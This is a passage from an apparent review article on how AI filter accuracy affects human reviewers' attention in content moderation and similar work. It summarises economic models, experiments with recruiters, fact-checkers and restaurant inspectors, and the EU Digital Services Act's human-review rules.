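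X had reduced its moderation team earlier. In May 2024 the European Commission said that X had almost 20% fewer moderators than it had reported the previous October, and that it now covered seven of the EU's official languages, down from 11.

Staff numbers alone do not show how much attention moderators give each post. If AI handles half of the review requests and the platform dismisses half of its moderators, each remaining moderator has as many posts as before. But those posts may be harder and so need more time. If the platform set its quotas when the queue contained many easy cases, it would then have to relax them, or moderators would have to read less closely.

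### Human review under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits how far platforms can automate appeals. Users have at least six months to challenge a moderation decision free of charge. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff", and not solely by automated means. The smallest companies are exempt. A platform may still remove a post automatically before any appeal, but it must tell the user when it does.

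The Act sets no minimum time for reviewing an appeal and does not specify what staff must read. A moderator who sees the AI's recommendation and accepts it within seconds might satisfy the wording but would give the user little protection. Most of the decisions she sees on appeal may well be right, which puts her in the same position as a moderator who reviews the verdicts of a good filter.

Platforms must also publish reports describing how they use automation, with indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. The reports must give the number of complaints and how often the platform reversed its decision. The largest platforms must also report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Since July 2025, platforms have had to collect these data in a common format, which should make it easier to compare platforms.

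### Why reversal rates and handling times are not enough

A low reversal rate may mean that moderators rarely make mistakes, or that the people who handle appeals rarely notice those mistakes. Two hypothetical teams review Filter Y's 1,980 correct flags and 98 wrong ones. Both approve all the correct flags. The careful team catches 80% of the wrong flags, and the careless team catches 30%. Half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 5% of the users whose posts broke the rules. Each team reviews appeals as carefully as it reviewed the flags.

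| | Careful team | Careless team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals before appeals | 20 | 69 |
| Appeals | 109 | 133 |
| Decisions reversed | 8 | 10 |
| Reversal rate | 7% | 8% |
| Wrong removals after appeals | 12 | 58 |

The two reversal rates are almost the same, but the careless team keeps nearly five times as many rule-abiding posts off the platform. If more careful people reviewed the appeals against that team's decisions, the reversal rate would rise, even though users would be better served. The rate also depends heavily on who appeals, and it is a poor measure of the violations a team missed, because the people who posted them have no reason to appeal.

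Handling time is easier to measure but just as hard to interpret, because moderators may spend longer on a post when they are reading carefully, when the post is long, or when they are tired. Under selective automation, a better filter removes the easy cases, so the average time can rise even if nobody becomes more attentive. More activity also may not lead to better decisions. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the model's verdicts took the most actions, but their rules for Wikipedia comments were not significantly more precise than those of people who also saw the reasons.

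None of these studies varied a filter's accuracy and measured how closely moderators looked at posts. Platforms may have run such tests privately. A platform could randomly assign moderators for several weeks to queues with different shares of wrong flags, using copies of old posts to create the extra wrong flags. It would plant the same known errors in every queue, record how many each moderator caught and whether she opened the context, and have careful reviewers check a sample of the final decisions.

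Wikipedia might offer a public version of this test, because the thresholds for its coloured dots have differed between language editions and changed over time, which affects how often a dot is right. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after ORES, but the rate of reverts varied too much over time to give a clear answer. They recommend that researchers plan field experiments with the communities that would take part.

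## The argument for a weaker AI, 2020 to 2026

The idea that an organisation might deliberately choose a less accurate AI comes mainly from economics. Psychologists had studied how people watch a machine of a given quality, and economists asked which quality an organisation should choose, given that its staff will respond to the choice. In the economists' models, people are attentive only when the benefit to them justifies the effort.

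### Who has the final say

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts an established model of authority in firms. In the model, an organisation chooses among several projects, which could be candidates for a job. One is best for the organisation, another is best for the employee, and a third would be so bad for both that picking blindly is worse than picking nothing.

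The employee finds out what the projects are worth with probability e, and raising e takes effort. The AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost, so E measures its quality. The best project for the organisation is worth B to it, and the employee's favourite is worth only αB. The employee gets b from her favourite and βb from the organisation's best project. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean the two sides' interests are closer.

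If the AI has authority, its choice stands whenever it knows the answer, and the employee's work counts only when it doesn't. The organisation can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

If the employee has authority, her choice stands whenever she knows the answer, and otherwise she takes the AI's recommendation. The organisation can then expect

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B.

Finding out is worth (1 − E)b to the employee when the AI decides, and (1 − Eβ)b when she decides. Both amounts shrink as the AI improves, so she works less under either arrangement. The second amount is larger because an employee with authority can replace the AI's choice with her own. An organisation might therefore leave the decision to a person who chooses less well than the AI, so that she works harder.

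Athey and colleagues work through a case where effort costs e²/2 and b = 1. The table uses their formulas with α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and shows the organisation's payoff as a share of B.

| AI's chance of knowing the answer | Employee's chance, if the AI decides | Payoff, if the AI decides | Employee's chance, if she decides | Payoff, if she decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% | 0.90 |
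| 25% | 75% | 0.76 | 88% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.73 | 75% | 0.80 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.81 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 55% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.95 |

An AI that can determine the answer half the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, because the organisation loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. The AI makes up for this loss only when it can determine the answer about 90% of the time. Athey and colleagues prove that if the organisation's interests differ enough from the employee's, or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, it will always want a better AI.

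The dip also depends on how good the employee is without help. In the table b is 1, which means she always finds the answer when she works alone. If b is 0.5, she finds it half the time, and every improvement in the AI raises the organisation's payoff, whoever decides. An organisation could try to raise b by paying for results, but *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that paying for accuracy alone becomes ever more expensive as the AI improves.

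Athey and colleagues name four kinds of AI that an organisation might want. A "replacement" AI makes decisions and an "augmentation" AI advises a person who decides, and both should be as good as possible. An "unreliable" AI also makes decisions, but the organisation keeps it worse than it could be so that staff keep working. An "antagonistic" AI advises a person who decides, but recommends things she dislikes so that she works harder to avoid having to accept them.

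Athey gives an example of the last kind in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). Managers who prefer to hire people like themselves might read every application more carefully if an unbiased AI kept recommending people unlike them. But they would be reading to argue for their own favourites, so the organisation would get more effort without fairer hiring. A moderator who resents a filter's decisions may likewise read closely for reasons that have little to do with the platform's rules.

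The AI in the basic model either gives the right answer or gives none. It is therefore closer to selective automation, where the filter leaves moderators the cases it cannot decide, than to verdict review. But the employee has to choose her effort before she learns whether the AI has found the answer. A moderator with a queue of undecided posts already knows that the filter has not settled them, so its success on other posts gives her no reason to put less effort into these. If the employee in the table could also wait for the AI's result, she would put full effort into every case it left open, and the dip under AI authority would disappear.

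Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion about weaker AI for a different reason. In their model, people work in sequence, and each sees whether the previous person made an effort. The manager sets pay so that anyone who follows a shirker will shirk too, and everybody works to avoid causing this. An AI that always works will not shirk in response, so the people before it have less to lose by shirking. Cheng and colleagues find that the manager may leave some AI capacity unused and, given the choice, would adopt an AI that can shirk. Their result concerns how colleagues motivate each other to work, so it would matter to a platform where several moderators handle the same post in turn, but not to a moderator who works through a queue alone.

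### When a more precise AI lowers accuracy

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), turned the argument into a model of a single reviewer, and then tested it on recruiters. In the model a candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score s between 0 and 1. The scores of good candidates have the probability density

a × s^(a − 1),

and those of bad candidates have its mirror image, a × (1 − s)^(a − 1). The number a is the AI's precision. When a is 1, every score is equally likely for both kinds of candidate, so the score is useless. As a grows, good candidates' scores crowd towards 1 and bad candidates' towards 0. If half of all candidates are good, a candidate with score s is good with probability

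s^(a − 1) / [s^(a − 1) + (1 − s)^(a − 1)].

The recruiter can accept the AI's verdict, which is based on its score, or spend effort C to find out whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and C is measured on the same scale. If a candidate is good with probability 0.9, accepting the AI's verdict is right 90% of the time, so checking can add only 0.1. She therefore checks only when the probability lies between C and 1 − C.

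Suppose C is 0.2, so she checks whenever the AI leaves her less than 80% sure. The third and fourth columns of the table follow from Dell'Acqua's assumptions. The last column changes one of them, so that checking gives the right answer only 90% of the time, and lowers C to 0.1. She still checks exactly the same cases.

| Precision (a) | AI alone | Cases checked | Team accuracy | Team accuracy if checks are 90% accurate |
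|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 98.6% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% | 90.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% | 93.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 98.8% | 98.2% |

Under Dell'Acqua's assumptions, team accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. The recruiter checks almost everything when the AI is poor, and is nearly always right. With a better AI, she accepts many verdicts that are probably but not certainly correct. Once the AI is excellent, she checks almost nothing, but its verdicts are nearly always right. An AI that is 65% accurate leads to better decisions than one that is 87.5% accurate.

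This result depends on checks always revealing the truth. A recruiter without AI would check every case and make no mistakes, so an AI can only lower her accuracy. If checks are 90% accurate, the dip almost vanishes. She would be right 90% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the weakest AI in the table, and well above 90% with the better ones. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that imperfect checking would change the shape from a U to a J and says that the basic tension would remain, but in this example the loss is only 0.4 percentage points.

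Even in the original version, the dip may be worth accepting. Replacing the 75% AI with the 82% AI lowers the team's accuracy by 0.3 points but cuts the share of cases the recruiter has to check from 60% to 39%. A platform short of moderators could use the time saved to review posts that nobody would otherwise have read.

The argument for a weaker AI also depends partly on the assumption that a person's check is all-or-nothing. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) instead let people gather as much or as little information as they like, with the effort depending on how much it reduces their uncertainty. They prove that AI advice then never makes decisions worse on average if there are only two possible states of the world, such as a post breaking the rules or not breaking them.

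Suppose a moderator working alone would read until she was 90% sure. If the filter's score leaves her 70% sure, she keeps reading until she is 90% sure either way. If it leaves her 97% sure, she reads no further. In both cases she ends up at least as sure as she would have been alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiter, by contrast, can end up less sure with an AI than without one. Alone she would always learn the truth, but if the AI leaves her 81% sure, she stops there.

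With three or more states, advice can do harm. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 10% of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from a treatment, 30% are mildly ill and gain 1, and the other 60% lose 3 if treated. Without AI, a doctor runs enough tests to treat about 86% of the severe cases and 45% of the mild ones, while harming very few of the others. The average gain is about 0.36 per patient. If an AI identifies every severe case and gives no other information, the doctor treats all of those. But the remaining patients look so unpromising as a group that she stops testing them and leaves every mild case untreated. The average gain falls to 0.30, although the AI made no mistakes. The doctor herself is better off because she no longer has to run the tests.

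Posts differ in how badly they break the rules, so moderators often have to do more than sort them into acceptable and unacceptable. If accurate filters make moderators less attentive, a filter that caught every death threat could lead them to stop looking for milder harassment in the remaining posts. Requiring moderators to check some of those posts would be a more sensible way to prevent this than making the filter miss some death threats.

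### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelancing site and told them they were screening applicants for a software engineering job. Each read 44 applications and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so he could score every decision as right or wrong. The recruiters saw a name and buttons that revealed parts of the application, so he could count how many parts each recruiter opened. They earned their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

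Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with a perfect AI, one that was about 85% accurate, one that was about 75% accurate, or none. The two imperfect AIs were real algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The 85% one was the best of those algorithms, and the 75% one combined two of middling quality. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications without it and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who had failed an attention check and analysed the remaining 5,184 decisions on these last 32 applications.

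The table combines the average for recruiters without AI with Dell’Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

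The clearest result was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent over 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in clicks was small and not statistically significant, so the first group seem to have spent the extra time thinking about what they had opened, or perhaps hesitating, more than looking for further information.

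Recruiters with the 85% AI were about as attentive as those with no AI, taking about as long and opening about as much. The weaker 75% AI made recruiters slower than having no AI did. Dell'Acqua's model does not explain this, since it predicts the most effort when there is no AI. The reason may be that weighing doubtful advice is extra work. The difference also shrank, from about 12 seconds in the first 16 of these applications to about 8 seconds in the last 16. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether any difference would remain after a month.

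The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The share of right decisions differed by one percentage point between recruiters using the two imperfect AIs, with a p-value of about 0.5, so a difference at least that large would be quite likely even if the AIs had the same effect. Dell'Acqua's other measure gave more credit for confident right decisions and penalised confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. On that measure, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher out of ten, with a p-value of 0.06 or 0.05 depending on which recruiter characteristics he adjusted for. He reports registering both measures in advance.

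A difference in moderators' confidence matters only if the platform uses it. A platform might send hesitant decisions to a second reviewer, and would then benefit from moderators who knew when they were unsure. If it simply removes or keeps each post, the share of correct decisions is the relevant measure.

Dell'Acqua found that experienced recruiters accounted for most of the weaker AI's benefit. Among the 72% who said they had considerable experience in recruiting, the 75% AI raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 points and the 85% AI raised it by 1.0. Among the rest, the 75% AI raised it by 0.4 points and the 85% AI by 2.5. The experienced recruiters also gained less from the perfect AI (10.9 points against 16.8), apparently because they overruled it more often. This would fit the idea that experts are better able to correct a poor AI but also more likely to make a good one's decisions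 worse. But only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis were less experienced, or about a dozen for each AI, and the uncertainty around most of these figures is larger than the differences between them.

### What the AI would have scored alone

The most damaging criticism of the experiment comes from the economist Jason Collins, who compares the recruiters with their own AIs in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation unread. Those whose AI was 75% accurate did about as well as it would have done alone. On his reading, the recruiters deferred to the AI too little, and employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

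The rates at which people followed advice allow only a rough estimate of how this happened, because they come from Dell'Acqua's adjusted averages.

| Per 100 applications | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mistakes | 25 | 15 |
| Mistakes the recruiters corrected | about 24 | about 8 |
| Right recommendations they overturned | about 23 | about 18 |

By this estimate, the recruiters with the weaker AI caught a far larger share of its mistakes, consistent with the argument for a weaker AI. They also rejected nearly a third of its good advice, which cancelled the gain. Catching 24 mistakes out of 25 is remarkable for people who got more than a quarter of applications wrong on their own. The weaker AI's mistakes may have been unusually easy to spot, in which case the two AIs differed in the kind of mistakes they made as well as the number.

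In the model, the dip occurs because a recruiter who makes an effort learns the truth. The experiment does not meet that condition, since recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time, less often than either AI. Moderators may do better, because they can sometimes find decisive evidence that a filter lacks, such as the earlier messages in a thread. The case for a weaker filter is stronger where moderators can find such evidence than where they see only the same few words as the filter.

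Collins also noticed that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while those with the 75% AI read that it had performed "well" and made "some". He suspects that people hardly respond to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that the wording may have caused the difference in results. If so, an employer could get the same attention by describing a good AI more cautiously, without making it less accurate. He would like to see a replication that mixes the descriptions and the accuracy levels. He guesses that the difference in recruiters' accuracy would not reappear, because a weak treatment and a p-value close to 0.05 are common signs of a chance result, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

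Popular accounts have been less careful. Recruiters with the high-quality AI did slightly better on both measures than those with no AI, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions. In 2026 HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* called the results "clear and striking", and still cited the study as a 2022 working paper. It suggests marking borderline cases as uncertain and having people engage with a case before they see the recommendation, and does not advise organisations to use worse AI. A platform could follow both suggestions with its best filter. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment does not support holding back accurate advice.

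### Counting the same evidence twice

A better AI can also lower accuracy without anyone paying less attention. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models a worker who combines her own evidence with the AI's as if the two were independent, although they overlap. Suppose a filter gives a comment a high score because it contains a slur. The moderator sees both the slur and the score and feels doubly sure that the comment breaks the rules, although the score is based on the same word she saw. If the comment was quoting the slur, she is now more likely to misjudge it.

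In this model, a worker who fully trusts the AI can become less accurate as the AI gets stronger if more than half of the evidence overlaps. A rule that adjusted how much the worker trusted the AI recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy in simulations with a strong AI, and almost nothing with a weak one. Double counting might be part of the reason the recruiters gained so little from the 85% AI, since they and the algorithm were judging the same applications, but the experiment did not measure it. Reading more carefully, which would remedy inattention, will not stop a moderator from counting the slur twice. Telling her which words produced the score might help more.

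### Proficiency and reliability

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) distinguishes two ways an AI can be better. A more proficient AI does more of the work when it succeeds, and a more reliable one succeeds more often. For example, a language model that summarises long threads for a moderator becomes more proficient if its good summaries cover more of what she needs to know, and more reliable if fewer of its summaries are useless.

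In their model, output depends on the total of the person's skill, her effort and the AI's contribution, and each extra unit of that total adds less output than the one before. The AI contributes an amount ā with probability q, its reliability, and otherwise contributes nothing. The person chooses her effort before she knows whether the AI has contributed.

In a simple example that leaves out skill, output is 2x − x² for a total x of up to 1, and each unit of effort costs 0.2. The AI works 80% of the time.

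| AI's contribution when it works | Person's effort | Output when the AI works | Output when it fails | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The person reduces her effort by the amount she expects the AI to contribute on average. Their average combined contribution therefore stays the same, but it is now too high when the AI works and too low when it fails. The excess adds almost nothing to a job that was nearly done, while the shortfall does a lot of harm. A more proficient AI makes this variation larger.

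Aouad and colleagues prove that a more proficient AI at first lowers output, p, when returns diminish at an accelerating rate, meaning that −p″(x)/p′(x) rises with x. Greater proficiency can raise output again once the AI contributes so much that the person makes no effort. If returns diminish at a slowing rate, as with a logarithm, greater proficiency always raises output. Nobody has measured which shape fits moderation. The accelerating case seems plausible for a post whose meaning becomes clear after a certain amount of reading, since further reading then adds almost nothing.

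In this example, there is no gain from a less reliable AI. If the AI that contributes 0.5 worked 95% of the time instead of 80%, average output would rise from 0.95 to 0.98. In another of the paper's examples, a less reliable AI can lead to more output. There, output rises in a straight line with effort until the job is finished, effort again costs 0.2 a unit, and the AI does the whole job when it works. A person whose AI works 79% of the time ignores it and always finishes the job herself. If it works 81% of the time, she relies on it completely, and average output falls from 1 to 0.81. An organisation whose AI works 81% of the time would therefore get more output by making it slightly worse or almost perfect.

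In another version of the model, people gain skill through effort and lose it over time. Even a perfectly reliable AI can then lower output in the long run, because people who rely on it stop learning, and they don't foresee this when they decide how hard to work. A platform that improved its filter might see no drop in accuracy in the first months, and find only later that its moderators had become worse at judging the cases the filter could not handle.

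The loss from unreliability disappears if people can judge the AI's work before deciding how much effort to make. They then work hard only when it has failed, and a more proficient AI never lowers output. A moderator can recognize a summary that is garbled or obviously about another thread without reading the thread itself. But if the summary reads well and leaves out the one message that shows the threat was a joke, she has to read the thread to discover the omission.

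## Tests of whether lost attention outweighs better advice, 2021 to 2026

A weaker AI improves decisions only if people's renewed effort helps more than the lost information hurts. Agarwal and colleagues designed their fact-checking experiment to compare these two effects.

### The function V(x)

In their set-up, an AI gives a calibrated estimate, x, of the probability that a statement is true. A person sees x, checks the statement as closely as she likes, and classifies it as true or false. V(x) is the probability that she is right, which depends, among other things, on how much effort she makes, what she finds and how far she trusts the AI. The AI alone would classify a statement as true if x is above 0.5 and false otherwise, and would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x).

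Suppose a weak AI rates 100 statements at 0.7. A better AI can tell some of them apart, and rates 50 of them at 0.5 and the other 50 at 0.9. The average is still 0.7, because 70 of the statements are true whichever AI reads them. The better AI leads to at least as many right answers if

½V(0.5) + ½V(0.9) ≥ V(0.7).

V is convex if this kind of inequality holds for every possible split, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never runs below the curve. The same comparison works for any AI whose estimates are a blurred version of a better AI's. So if V is convex, more informative advice cannot lower the team's accuracy, even if it makes people less attentive.

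Two hypothetical reviewers show how effort affects the result. The steady reviewer always makes the same check, which is right 80% of the time, and follows the AI only when its confidence is above 80%. The selective reviewer, like the recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model, makes a perfect check if she is less than 80% sure after seeing the AI's verdict, and otherwise accepts that verdict.

| | Right when x is 0.5 | Right when x is 0.7 | Right when x is 0.9 | Accuracy with the weak AI | Accuracy with the better AI |
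|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady reviewer | 80% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Selective reviewer | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% |

The steady reviewer's V is flat in the middle and rises at both ends, so it is convex. The selective reviewer's V is 1 in the middle, drops to 0.8 at the point where she stops checking, and then climbs back towards 1. That drop allows the weak AI to do better. Economists call the loss of effort "effort crowd-out". V can stay convex if the loss is small, but not if people's own contribution falls faster than the AI's growing certainty can make up for it.

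The argument assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on x. This means she would do equally well on statements rated 0.7 whether the AI's actual estimate for each one is 0.7 or it has the correct answers and reports only that 70% are true. If the assumption holds, one experiment measuring V is enough to predict how well people would do with untested advice.

### Less time, but no dip

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults online and had each judge 30 statements from a database built on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants saw the statement, the AI's estimate and a link to a Google search, then used a slider to give their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and a chance of winning $20 that rose with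 their accuracy. They saw the right answer after each statement.

People spent an average of 47 seconds on each statement and reported using an outside source for 64% of statements. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated as 50% likely to be true. This is clear evidence that confident advice reduces effort.

Participants classified 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% that the AI would have scored alone. They beat the AI only in doubtful cases, when x was between 0.33 and 0.69. At an x of 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI's answer would have been right 50% of the time. In clearer cases, outside that range, they would have done better to accept the AI's answer without looking.

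The estimated V was close to convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity (p = 0.96). Participants paid less attention when the AI was confident, but the benefit of its confident estimates outweighed the loss of attention.

### Five ways to use the same AI

A second stage, in September 2024, tested the predictions. About 2,000 new participants each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. The table counts the human time spent on automated statements as zero.

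| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides clear cases and advises on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides clear cases and gives no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 |
| People decide every case, with the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide every case, with the estimate rounded to one of three values | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 |
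| People decide every case without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 |

People were more attentive when the AI's advice was withheld, which is the most extreme way to weaken it. They spent about four seconds longer on each statement and used outside sources for 69% of statements instead of 63%. But their accuracy was about 3.5 percentage points lower than with the advice.

The best results came from selective automation, which also took less than half as much human time as having people decide every case. Once the AI had taken the clear cases, showing people its estimates for the others improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. An estimate near 0.5 gives a person little information. Advice that includes evidence might help more. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, also found that dividing fact-checking between people and AI according to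 the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. In their experiments, an AI assistant improved people's accuracy further, though the type of assistance mattered.

If moderators behaved like these fact-checkers, a platform should have them review Filter X's flags, 45% of which are right, and let Filter Y act alone on its flags, 95% of which are right. But real moderators may know their subject better than members of the public know Wikipedia, and a platform may consider some mistakes worse than others. Either difference would move the boundaries of 0.33 and 0.69.

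One prediction was clearly off, as people without advice were 1.6 points more accurate than V implied. This is probably because the statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easier for people. Accuracy therefore does not depend on x alone. The error is small, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does not change the ranking of the arrangements.

### Overconfidence did more harm than lost effort

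Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate each participant's own evidence was, apart from the AI's advice, to see whether spending less time on a statement meant learning less about it. Seeing the advice lowered that accuracy by only about 0.1 points overall, which is indistinguishable from no effect, but by 2.7 points for statements that the AI rated below 0.25. Participants seem to have cut mostly effort that was helping them little.

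A larger problem was that they trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues summarised how people combined the two sources with the rule

logit p = 0.8 × logit x + 1.6 × logit s,

where p is the probability a person reports, s is the probability that her own evidence supports, and logit turns a probability into the logarithm of its odds. If the two sources are independent and half of all statements are true, both weights should be 1.

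If the AI rates a statement at 0.8 and a reader's quick search suggests a probability of 0.3, combining the evidence correctly makes the statement 63% likely to be true. With the weights participants used, the figure is 44%, so the reader calls it false. The researchers estimated that correcting the participants' overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting them to weight the AI correctly would have added 0.1.

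Professionals may make the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 and their own evidence a weight of 0.87. In the example above, those weights give 41%, which leads to the same wrong answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid such mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a person or the AI alone, and few to a person with AI advice.

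When moderators overturn correct flags, a platform might mistake overconfidence for inattention. If the moderators are overconfident, a weaker filter would give them more reason to trust themselves without improving their judgment.

### The same people with a stronger AI

GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later had GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, rate 5,000 of the statements. They used V to predict how well people would do with its advice. The table compares the two models on the same statements.

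| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in that arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Even if people kept the final say on every statement, the stronger AI would raise their accuracy by about nine points, whereas the case for a weaker AI requires their accuracy to fall. But people's final answers would now be more than three points less accurate than the AI's own. Leaving people only the doubtful statements would avoid that loss, but it would add less than half a point to the AI's accuracy alone, because most of those statements would be near the edge of the doubtful range, where people are hardly more accurate than the AI.

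These are predictions, since nobody in the experiment worked with GPT-5.6 Sol. A participant who judged 30 statements saw GPT-4o favor the wrong answer about eight times. With GPT-5.6 Sol, she would see this about four times, so she might check its estimates less, even doubtful ones. V would then depend on which AI people used, and the predictions for people would be too optimistic.

Errors in the answer key also become a bigger problem as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that small sample is representative, the model's true error rate would be nearer 5% than 14%. Platforms that judge moderators against agreed answers have the same problem, because a moderator who disagrees with both the filter and the answer key may be right.

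### Long shifts and rare errors

The fact-checkers chose how much effort to put into each statement, and they had good reason to choose well because they earned money for right answers and learned at once whether they had been right. They typically finished in about 44 minutes, and about a third of the statements were false. An auditor who works with a very accurate filter, by contrast, may do the job for months, seldom learns of her mistakes and hardly ever finds a violation. The prevalence effect could make her miss a larger share of the violations that are there.

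Her accuracy would then depend on what else was in her queue as well as on x. A fact-checker who sees a rating of 0.95 between two doubtful ones may still be in the habit of looking things up, while a moderator who has just approved 300 flags with that rating may have lost the habit. The experiment therefore tests whether people sensibly save effort on a mixed set of cases, but gives little evidence about whether they can stay alert when almost every case is the same.

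Agarwal and colleagues also varied the confidence of one AI from statement to statement, whereas Dell'Acqua gave different recruiters AIs of different overall accuracy. The two methods test the same thing if only x matters, but not if people form a general opinion of an AI and check it accordingly. The second stage partly addresses this difference, because its arrangements amounted to AIs with different amounts of information. But each participant judged only eight statements under each arrangement, which is little time to grow complacent.

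The two experiments found similar drops in effort when people with AI advice were compared with people without it. Fact-checkers with advice spent about 8% less time, and recruiters with the better of two AIs spent about 7% less time on each application. Agarwal and colleagues describe their effect as much smaller than the drop of nearly 40% that Dell'Acqua found, but his figure compares recruiters using one AI with recruiters using another.

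### Restaurant inspectors who kept their own plans

In ordinary work, people may ignore good advice altogether. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022; first circulated in 2021) studied a trial in the inspection department of a large American city, where 20 to 30 inspectors used their own judgment to decide which restaurants to visit.

For about eight weeks in early 2016, the city gave each inspector shuffled lists that combined three sets of restaurants. The inspector had chosen the first set, a simple algorithm selected the second by averaging each restaurant's past violations, and a machine-learning model selected the third using past violations and data from the review site Yelp. The city told inspectors that it had used data to add restaurants, but did not mention algorithms.

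Inspectors scored violations by severity, from one point for a minor defect to five for a risk of food poisoning. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked among their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. The simple algorithm's choices averaged about 4.9 points more, and the machine-learning model's about 5.0 more. Yet the inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, 29% of those that only the simple algorithm had ranked highly, and 27% of those that only the model had.

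When the city asked inspectors why they hadn't followed the lists, they most often said that the lists ignored distance. But the algorithms' lists often included a restaurant closer than the one an inspector visited next. Glaeser and colleagues also found no good evidence that inspectors prioritised overdue visits or more serious violations. They suspect that inspectors relied on rules of thumb, such as favouring older businesses. The scores cover only the 361 of 1,042 listed restaurants that inspectors visited, so the algorithms' true advantage could be larger or smaller.

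The trial cannot show how inspectors respond to a more accurate algorithm, though it is sometimes grouped with evidence about AI quality and effort. The two algorithms differed by only 0.15 points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The researchers also recorded which restaurants inspectors visited, but not how carefully they inspected the kitchens. The results concern the other half of the problem, which is that people who stay fully involved may reject good advice.

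That habit seems to be common. The 2022 version drew on interviews with 29 inspection departments. The published version, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues' *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (2024), drew on interviews with 55. In one department described in the 2022 version, 39% of 36 inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations.

### Whether people notice how accurate an AI is

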